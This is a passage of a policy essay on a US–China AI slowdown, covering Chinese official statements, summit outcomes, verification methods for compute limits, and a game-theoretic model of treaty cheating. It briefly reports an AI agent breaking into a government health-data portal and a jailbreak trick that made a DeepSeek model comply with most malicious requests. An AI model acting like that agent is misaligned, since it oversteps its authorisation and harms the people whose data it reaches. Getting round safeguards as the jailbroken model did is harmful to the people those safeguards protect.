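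The most serious worry is that all of these estimates come from a period when people still did most AI research. Suppose America stops just short of AI that can do the research by itself, and China reaches that point a year later and keeps going. China's progress would then no longer depend much on American models, and within months it could be as far ahead as it had been behind. The AI Futures Project answers that America would speed up again first. That would require American officials to notice in time and companies to restart quickly, possibly before the safety work is finished.

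A short, moderate American slowdown could therefore be worth its risks, particularly if it has a set end date and companies use the time to secure their models. An open-ended one is much harder to defend, and the hawks' objections to it are largely right. The AI Futures Project itself thinks that America can gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. On that estimate, if alignment takes more than a year, America would need China to slow down too.

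## The objection that China would not agree

America cannot order China to slow down, so any slowdown beyond that first year depends on China's consent. David Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to agree, and Amodei has said much the same about a full pause.

The objection is most serious if the two governments' terms are incompatible. Washington might sign only if it keeps its lead and its chip controls, while Beijing might sign only if it can catch up and buy chips. No agreement could then satisfy both, and America would still have to choose between racing and slowing alone. Campaigners for mutual restraint who can't accept racing might end up pressing for a one-sided slowdown.

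To show this, a hawk needs evidence that China would refuse particular terms. Chinese dislike of American speeches is not enough. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, and in 1987 its leader signed a treaty with him that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The hawk would also need to show that China would still refuse after a serious offer and a major accident. A serious offer would name a limit that binds both countries, explain how each would verify the other's compliance, and specify what would happen to the chip controls.

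### What Beijing has said

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to American calls for a slowdown by describing the discussion as "fear-mongering" that would only hamper sound global governance of AI. Forlini (2026), who reports his remarks in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, concludes that Xi, like Trump, has rejected the idea. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Beijing also said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook".

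Guo's statement is weaker evidence that China would refuse than it seems. In the longer version that Sputnik reprinted from Global Times, he criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which could also apply to an unrestrained AI race. He did not mention a limit on training in the quoted remarks, and Washington had not offered one.

China's criticism of Amodei's essay is only weak evidence that it would reject an agreement to slow AI. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China would accept some workable agreement. An unwilling China would almost certainly have criticised the essay, say with 95 percent probability. A willing China would probably have criticised it too, say with 80 percent probability, because Amodei also wanted tighter chip controls. On these rough numbers, the criticism should lower the reader's estimate only from 20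 percent to about 17 percent.

China turning down a serious offer would be much stronger evidence that it is unwilling. If a willing China would refuse such an offer only 20 percent of the time, perhaps to bargain for better terms, the estimate would fall to 5 percent. All these numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend much on the exact values.

Chinese officials have also made friendlier statements. Two weeks after his first remarks, Guo said that China was willing to keep talking to America about AI, but insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further and proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S.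 joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

These offers are vague, and a country can want rules for AI without wanting less of it. The two countries may also disagree about the forum. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in November that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.) He might prefer a two-country agreement to a UN process, but Beijing would then have to accept a smaller role for the UN than it says it wants.

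Scientists have been more specific. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, produced a statement in Beijing proposing red lines for AI development. One of them, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), is that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. This is close to the easiest of Amodei's possible agreements, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The scientists can't commit their governments, but they have shown that experts from both countries can agree on wording.

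### Whose lead would an agreement protect?

Chinese commentators' more substantial reason for refusing is that a slowdown would help America stay ahead. In the Global Times article, Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade dismisses the warnings about runaway AI as a face-saving story for companies whose huge investments have not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong whom Forlini interviewed, calls Amodei's essay "self-serving" and an attempt to keep a vanishing lead.

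They are guessing at motives, and Global Times is a state newspaper with a view to promote, but the suspicion is reasonable because some agreements would preserve the American lead. Suppose China is nine months behind and both countries agree to advance at half their present speed. China would then need 18 months to reach the point where America is today, so an agreement that bound both countries equally would make the American lead last twice as long.

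A ceiling has the opposite effect. If both countries must stop at a fixed level, as in Plan A, China can catch up while America waits. China therefore has reason to prefer a ceiling, and America has reason to prefer a speed limit. The objection is strongest if America will sign only a deal that preserves its lead and China will sign only one that ends it, because no deal could do both.

Chip controls make an agreement with China harder. Amodei's essay recommends them alongside the slowdown, so to Beijing the package looks like less progress and no chips. If China refused that package, we would learn little about whether it would accept a better one. Washington's position on chips seems less fixed than its position on AI leadership. Trump suggested in November that America could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced (HeadTopics,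 *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). If he is prepared to sell them eventually, he might sell them earlier in return for a limit on training, for use in data centres that American inspectors could visit. Many hawks would hate this trade, but if America rejected it, American terms would be part of the reason the two countries failed to agree.

Supporters of an agreement argue that China should want to stop a race it is losing. Its interest in stopping depends on how far behind it thinks it is. In September Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If Xi agrees, he has a strong reason to negotiate before America wins. But Global Times, citing Stanford's AI Index for 2026, reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk to 2.7 percent. If the Chinese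 government believes this, it may prefer to wait a few months and negotiate as an equal, or not negotiate at all.

If China is far behind, as some American hawks say, it therefore has a reason to sign. The argument that China would refuse would be stronger if China were close behind and gaining.

### What the summits produced

US and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes talks just before the September summit as the two governments' first. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme on the Chinese state broadcaster, lists the earlier steps, and the table adds the latest.

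| Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First talks between the governments, on risks and global governance |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments will hold a dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and further talks in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military decisions, by the American account |

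The two governments described the September agreement in similar terms. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording, without promising to use it, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The difference is small, but the American government claimed more agreement than the Chinese government confirmed, which is a reason for caution about later claims.

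In a speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would have been useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant, had told Forlini in September that the two countries still lacked a basic understanding of which models to test and how. Without that understanding, they could hardly agree on which models to limit.

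Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent afterwards highlighted their agreement that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which actions count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

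The Chinese side confirmed part of the message. According to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That aim is broader than Bessent's, and the promise is vaguer.

On 20 November Trump went further, telling reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Even so, the announcement was a notable change from September, when he said he would rather not "integrate" with China.

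These agreements show that China will agree to some things about AI. They are much weaker evidence that it would agree to limit frontier AI, because none of them restricts how either country builds its models. The military agreement might require China to give something up, since Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that its armed forces want AI to make decisions faster than an enemy can. But nobody can check whether either side keeps that promise, so it was easy to make. The incident channel requires little of either side, yet EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

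The chip dispute did not stop the talks. America's new rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day the presidents met. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, yet the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Beijing is evidently willing to discuss AI safety while America restricts its access to chips. It is much less clear whether Beijing would also accept a limit on training under those conditions.

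### Is China racing?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Their examples of talk about an AI race are American. In 2024, for instance, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

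Amadori and colleagues draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who argues that the race narrative is largely American. In a passage they quote, he finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely, so he does not claim that such a race would be unwinnable. The dispute is over whether the Chinese government is now organising itself to reach that point first.

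A hawk can reply that investment and strategy matter more than rhetoric. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Forlini that Xi sees AI as "a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the technological balance of power". The head of Alibaba has called artificial general intelligence his company's main objective. China is also building its own chip industry, though Bessent thinks it is many years behind.

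Both descriptions could be right. A country can compete hard to sell AI and to use it in its factories and military without trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Global Times see China competing mainly on cost, openness and distribution. China has far less AI computing capacity than America, but this is partly because of American export controls, so the gap doesn't prove a lack of ambition.

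If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, China would lose less from a limit on the most capable models than hawks assume, provided that the limit left existing models alone. But his view also creates a difficulty for supporters of a treaty, because a government that regards superintelligence as a distant or foreign idea has little reason to let inspectors into its data centres to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues also write "not yet", and hawks can reasonably worry that a country with China's resources could change its mind within a year or two, particularly if American officials keep saying that whoever wins AI wins.

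### The offer nobody has made

The American government has never proposed a joint limit on frontier training to China. In September, Trump's reason for this was that America is ahead. Chinese commentators cite the American wish to stay ahead as evidence that talk of a slowdown is insincere, and American critics can cite those comments as evidence that China would refuse. Each government can thus use the other's position to justify its own without having to reject an actual proposal. America similarly never tested the Soviet freeze proposal of 1983.

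Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, complains in the Global Times article that Americans assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". Chinese analysts make much the same assumption when they treat every American safety proposal as a trick.

Hawks can fairly answer that Beijing could also make the first offer. Wang Yi's invitation in October included no limit on training and no inspections. A government that trailed in the race and badly wanted to stop it might have published a draft agreement by now. The lack of one is some evidence that China is unwilling, though a country that is behind may also avoid proposing a halt for fear of looking like it is losing.

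Expert forecasts that an AI treaty is unlikely don't show which country would refuse one. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Triolo said in September that any kind of agreement was a long way off. Both know the subject well, but a treaty can be unlikely because China would reject it, because America would never propose it, or because neither government has worked out what it wants. Only the first reason supports the objection. Someone who advises Washington not to make an offer can't also cite the absence of a treaty as proof that China would have rejected one.

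The United States could learn more about whether China would agree without first slowing its own AI development. It could propose a joint ban on using AI to make biological weapons, or a definition of the incidents that each side must report. If China refused even those, hawks would have much better evidence than a spokesperson's remark. If China accepted them, the United States could propose a limit on training and ask what China would want in return. China might use the talks to demand chips in advance or to encourage Congress to slow American AI before a deal. The United States can limit that risk by making no concessions until both sides sign.

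In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that America "will decisively win". China would then know that it had no better option. Aschenbrenner expects China to agree under the right conditions, so he disagrees with supporters of a slowdown about when to negotiate. His plan is a poor substitute for slowing down, because America would first have to build most of the systems that the slowdown is meant to delay. Rendall and colleagues add that America might not win.

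### Preparing for a different answer

Even if China would refuse today, it could agree after an accident. CCTV News reports that Washington and Moscow had no fast, reliable way to communicate during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The crisis made both governments want a direct line, which they agreed on the following June and had working by August.

An AI accident may not have this effect, because Beijing could decide that American companies are careless and that China should carry on more carefully. CCTV News gave plenty of attention to an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health-data portal, and such stories can support either conclusion. The US–China incident channel isn't clear evidence that accidents change minds. Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, told the programme that the two governments had agreed to it in principle in May, two months before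 the attack on Hugging Face.

But a hotline took ten months, and Amodei expects the checks for an AI speed limit to take years to build. Suppose the checks take three years, and that after an accident both governments stay willing to sign for one year. If work starts after the accident, that willingness will end two years before the checks are ready. The work would have to start at least two years before the accident, while China was still refusing, so China's refusal to sign now is a poor reason not to prepare.

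Research into inspection does not limit any country's AI development, although a hawk may worry that preparing for a treaty will create pressure for a one-sided slowdown. Much of this research would also be useful without a treaty. Devices that report where advanced chips are would help America enforce its export controls, and better ways of finding hidden data centres would show how fast China is really advancing.

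## The objection that cheating would not be caught in time

Even if China signs, a hawk can object that it would go on building in secret while the United States kept its promise, and that Washington would find out too late. The United States would then be slowing down alone in practice, despite the agreement.

The premise that cheating would not be caught in time is the strongest support for applying the "China will race ahead" objection to a joint slowdown, because specifying that the slowdown would be inspected doesn't answer it. The objection requires that China cheats, America complies, and America discovers the breach only after it has lost its position. It therefore depends on how long detection takes as well as on China's intentions.

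### China's record and America's laws

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the case from history in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. They argue that China consistently accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop other countries from enforcing the parts it dislikes. They believe Beijing favours international limits on AI because it intends to cheat on them, and because a country that is behind gains when everyone else slows down.

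Their best argument is that a treaty would bind America more tightly than China, even if both governments signed it with equally bad intentions. The United States and its allies have the rule of law, so an American company that secretly trained a banned model would risk prosecution, and any of its employees could expose it. In China, the Communist Party decides whether companies follow the rules.

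Dodge and Hochberg compare this to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and to Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They add that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while a cheating opponent went on learning. American AI researchers who had stopped working at the frontier might likewise be slower to recognise a Chinese system that had passed it.

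China's record deserves some weight, as the Soviet record did in the freeze debate, and is a reason to raise u, the chance of an unanswered breach. But the article's evidence is thin, since its one concrete example of how China treats trade agreements is an essay on the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telecoms equipment. Cheating on a trade deal also does the cheater little harm if nobody retaliates, whereas cheating on an AI agreement could restart a race against a country with far more computing power.

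The Versailles example gives real reason to worry that America might find a Chinese breach and do nothing, but it is weak evidence that America would miss one. As Dodge and Hochberg say themselves, the other parties knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the political will to enforce it, so better inspectors would not have helped.

The rule of law does not require America to stay in a treaty that the other side is breaking. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the 1987 missile treaty that Reagan had signed, citing Russian violations. Hawks can count this as another case of cheating, but America did notice the violations and leave the treaty.

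Dodge and Hochberg expect China to take part in an agreement only as far as its leaders see an advantage in it. Supporters of an agreement can accept that, because inspection is designed for governments that would cheat if they benefited from it. But supporters then have to show that inspectors could prevent a government from benefiting by cheating, and the article calls meaningful verification "almost impossible" against a hostile government.

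### What inspectors would check

The article's main reason is that AI doesn't resemble a missile. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and nothing that an inspector could count would change in between. (A footnote discloses that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article, which doesn't make it wrong.)

This is a good argument against policing how people use a model. But the main proposals limit training, which takes thousands of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would, for example, ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure that PauseAI uses. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors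 at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no approval.

To enforce these limits, both countries would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

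At the declared sites, they would use cameras, measure electricity consumption, and repeat some of the declared work to check whether the owner had described it honestly. They could also slow the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections would let a company serve its customers but not train a new model.

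Better methods let people train an equally capable model with fewer chips, so counting chips is not enough. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so tracking many of them may be feasible.

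The draft is weaker on undeclared sites. If the United States suspected one, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and China would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus on a council whose first members are the United States and China, so China could veto an inspection of one of its own military bases. Hawks are right to object, but negotiators could fix this by giving each country a few inspections a year that the other can't refuse.

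### Which checks exist today

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, so he is not neutral about it, but that makes his doubts about verification more convincing.

| Check | Status | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, electricity data and spying | Governments already use them | Small sites and military bases |
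| Tracking new chips | Practical while few factories make them, but no joint scheme exists | A wider spread of chip factories |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Routine at nuclear sites, only a proposal for AI | Sites that nobody declares |
| Switching chips off while inspectors watch | Possible with current technology | Also ends useful work on those chips |
| Devices that report a chip's location or tell training from use | Prototypes and demonstrations | Tampering by a government |
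| Limits on research | Proposal | Small teams, and AI that does research itself |
| Proof that a country has deleted a model | Unsolved | Copies are easy to make and hide |

Nuclear inspections are an encouraging precedent for the routine parts of verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has put over 23,000 seals on equipment and material around the world. Inspectors could do much the same in a declared data centre with existing technology.

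The devices inside chips would take longer to develop. MIRI relies on an outside estimate of two to five years for versions that could withstand a government trying to cheat covertly. Less secure versions might take only months. Until the more secure versions exist, inspectors would have to work at the sites continuously or make sure the chips stayed off.

### Hidden chips and better methods

A cheat would avoid the declared sites. MIRI thinks intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. It says it is "unclear" whether they could find one with 1,000, and it expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. It also estimates that 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned size, so one can calculate what each hidden cluster could do.

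| Hidden chips | Time to reach the banned size | Time for a run 100 times larger | Could spies find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | With difficulty |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easily |

The hawk should worry most about the middle rows of the table. A cheat with a thousand hidden chips could break the treaty within two weeks, but the banned size was slightly below that of leading models in 2025. The cheat would probably need many more chips or several years to build something well beyond the best declared models.

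Better methods shorten that time. Barnett reports estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, after two years of progress, 1,000 chips could do in about four months what takes them three years today. At the highest rate, they could do it in about three weeks after a single year. Much of the case for verification depends on where the true rate falls in this wide range.

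A ban on research would slow this progress, but it is the hardest part to verify. Large projects need many people and chips, but MIRI concedes that developing an entirely different kind of AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Barnett adds that limits on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do the research.

Smuggling is a problem too, because smuggled chips may leave no sales records. Dodge and Hochberg point out that chips already get past existing export controls. Singapore, for example, charged three men in 2025 with fraud over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. This is good evidence against relying on paperwork, but it also counts against Dodge and Hochberg's own plan to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment through stricter controls. If America can learn to track chips well enough to enforce those controls, it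 will have solved part of the verification problem.

Their argument about legal briefs and phishing would also become much stronger if somebody had already trained a dangerous model, because an agreement would then be much harder to check. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors would have to police its use on small clusters, and China could never prove that it had deleted every copy. MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up creating superintelligence much. Amodei's claim that recursive self-improvement has begun makes that judgement look out of date.

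### How long is "too late"?

Gan's model quantifies how soon cheating would have to be caught. In his example, the leader is six months ahead when both countries stop, and the follower then secretly starts again. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already learned (diffusion). Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

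In the simplest version, let G be the gap in capability, a the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Then

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The term δG/a is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion starts out about four times as fast as the follower's own research, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, so a six-month lead gives America 12 months. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to calculate that diffusion made up about 80 percent of the follower's progress.

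The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. With a catch-up time of 12 months, America would have 12 months to find the breach if it could restart at once, and 10 if restarting took two months.

### The least monitoring that deters, and the most that pays

In the model, the two countries agree on how intensively to monitor each other, and each pays for it. Then each decides whether to keep the agreement or break it secretly. Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of findings inspectors would make each month during a breach. If the response window is w months, inspectors catch a breach in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw).

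With Gan's payoffs, a cheater gains 0.7 if the cheating works (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if it fails, because getting caught leads back to a race (1.0). Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent (0.7 divided by 2.2). Over a 12-month window, that takes 0.032 findings a month.

This standard is surprisingly low. At that intensity, inspectors would need 31 months on average to find a breach, far longer than the window. The agreement would still deter a government that made this calculation, because a one-in-three chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating worse on average than complying.

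But if China tried anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. It might try because its leaders valued a breakout more than they do in the model, or believed their secret programme was unusually well hidden. In the break-even condition, u is about 7 percent for a hawk who puts the chance of an attempt at 10 percent, and 68 percent for one who is sure that China would try.

More monitoring would help, but each country will accept only a limited amount. An agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces this advantage by 27 for each finding a month. Neither country would therefore accept more than 1.5 divided by 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Cooperation is possible when this limit is above the minimum rate needed for deterrence, as it is in the example, at least at first.

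Even at the upper bound of 0.056 findings a month, an attempted breakout would succeed about 51 percent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the most either country would accept. A hawk can reasonably refuse to risk America's position on those odds, even if the agreement would probably deter China.

### Why the window shrinks

In the model, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, although neither country may use it to build more capable systems. A secret programme that starts in the second year therefore has more computing power than one that starts on the first day, but the same gap to close.

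| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would prefer it to a pause with enough monitoring. The two bounds meet at month 18.9, when the window for catching a breach has shrunk to 6.89 months. A fixed inspection standard would not account for this change. Finding a breach after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause, but too late for a breach that began in month 12.

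The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain possible until at least month 31.8. (The model stops there because so little of its 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower caught up.) If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. A delay in restarting also makes the last date earlier, moving it from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two.

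These results should worry supporters of long pauses, such as the five-year pause in Plan A. But some treaty terms could make cooperation last longer. MIRI's draft would let its council cap the number of new AI chips each year, which Gan's example doesn't include. Growth matters, since doubling every three months would end cooperation at month 10.9. Committing both countries to equal safety research would also make the agreement more valuable to them, which extends it to month 25.5 in the example.

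Measures against copying would also help. Halving the rate at which advances diffuse to the follower lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. American companies that protect their models against theft and distillation therefore also make a future agreement safer.

### How much depends on the assumptions

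Gan's payoffs and calibration are illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter.

In the model, a successful breakout is worth 3.2. If that value were above about 3.9 and nothing else changed, deterrence would not be worthwhile even on the first day. A hawk who expects the winner to dominate the world would set the value far higher, and this is probably the best argument a hawk can draw from the model.

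But catching up may matter less than the model assumes. In the model, a follower that draws level has won the advantage. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches AI that outperforms top human experts first. The follower had depended on diffusion, so once it was ahead it had nothing left to copy. A temporary Chinese lead would be decisive only if China could use it to do something like disable American data centres.

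The objection about cheating also gets stronger as China acquires more chips. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could then start at the original cost of monitoring, though one could at half that cost. Supporters of a treaty therefore have a reason not to wait.

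China may also fear a secret American advance. The main example assumes that China, as the follower, always has 12 months to respond to one. If that window also shrinks, and an American breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

The model also assumes that inspectors are as likely to find a small secret programme as a large one. In practice, a cheat would have to choose between a large programme that works quickly and a small one that is easier to hide. This trade-off favours the inspectors, though perhaps not by much. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research needs only 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. On the rough figures for smuggling and national capacity, China's smuggled chips come to about 4 percent of American capacity, so hiding half of them might be enough.

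### Would America respond?

The model's deterrent works only if the victim would restart. In the main example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. But a country that agreed to a pause because it thought racing could be catastrophic may still not want to race.

Gan tests this by replacing the payoff example's risks with those from his simulation, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a full 36-month joint pause has a 2.3 percent chance. With those risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart the race becomes believable. By month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive,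 so cooperation is possible only in the roughly four months between.

Lower risks don't solve the problem. In a milder version, where a race has a 28 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat to restart is believable from the first day. But avoiding the race is worth less, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. These results also depend on the other payoffs, but they show that a treaty can fail because people fear AI too much or too little.

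MIRI's draft relies on a different threat, allowing other countries to answer a breach with sanctions, then sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes as a last resort. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If America followed those rules, it could not answer a Chinese breach by restarting. In the model, a 12-month delay would use up the whole response window.

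Those measures could stop a secret project without restarting the race, but an American president might hesitate to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. Barnett accepts that leaders may be unwilling to commit to force, but expects that those worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably follow through. The failure to enforce the Treaty of Versailles is a reason to doubt that. A negotiator who took this objection seriously would let a country resume work quickly after a proven breach, even though MIRI would see a new race as the disaster its treaty was meant to prevent.

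### What the hawk still has to show

China could cheat, and some of its cheating might go undetected for years. But to use this as an argument against a mutual agreement, a hawk has to show that finding a breach and responding to it would probably take longer than China needs to catch up. Finding a hidden cluster after eight months would be too late if China needed six months to catch up, but not if it needed 12.

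A hawk who can't show that cheating would be caught too late could still argue that China would value a breakout so highly that even a good chance of getting caught wouldn't deter it. That argument would need evidence about what Chinese leaders expect to gain from superintelligence, and a record of broken trade agreements provides little.

Dodge and Hochberg don't estimate how long detection would take. Supporters, who want America to depend on the inspectors, don't have a reliable figure either. The US government could get a first estimate without Chinese help by asking one agency to hide 1,000 chips in the United States and another to find them. If the search took two years, the hawks would have much better evidence than they have now. If it took three months, they would have to explain why searching in China would be so much slower.

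## Objections that hold even if both sides comply

Even if China signs an agreement, both countries comply, and inspectors can prove it, a hawk can still prefer the race. In terms of the break-even condition, this hawk thinks C, where both countries hold back, is worth no more to America than R, where both race.

Whether a joint slowdown is better than a race depends mainly on how dangerous and how beneficial advanced AI would be. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that without very strong evidence of danger, both sides would have good reason to keep going because the technology has so much economic and military value. A hawk who agrees with him could oppose a joint slowdown even if they trusted China to comply.

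### The leader would give up a victory

The country that is ahead in AI may give up more in a joint pause. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, argues that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year once robots do all the work. Within a decade, the leaders would far outproduce everyone else and could build enough drones and missile interceptors to dominate any rival. If America can reach that point first and safely, a pause gives up this advantage even if China keeps every promise.

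Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a more moderate case for a lead. The company thinks tighter chip controls and measures against copying could put America 12–24 months ahead by 2028. China would then not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. Anthropic mainly fears repression, because authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, and AI may remove that limit on their power.

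Anthropic also thinks Chinese companies are less careful. By its count, only three of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government centre found that when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the DeepSeek finding came from the government centre.

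Most of this objection is an argument against letting China lead, which a joint halt would not do. If America is nine months ahead when both countries stop, it is still nine months ahead when they start again, so the halt only delays its victory. The hardware gap might even grow in the meantime. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and only 2 percent in 2027. But America would lose this advantage if it gave up its chip controls to get China to sign.

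A halt at a common ceiling would let China catch up. As an illustration, suppose America values a safe American victory at 100, a safe Chinese victory at 20, and a race in which humans lose control of AI at 0. If America has an 80 percent chance of winning, a race with no risk of losing control is worth 84. If the ceiling gives each country an even chance of winning the later race, that race is worth at most 60. America should then refuse the ceiling, even if the pause made AI perfectly safe, unless racing now has more than a 29 percent chance of ending in a loss of control. A halt that preserves America's lead doesn't change its odds of winning, so any reduction in the risk of losing control is a gain to weigh against the drawbacks of delay.

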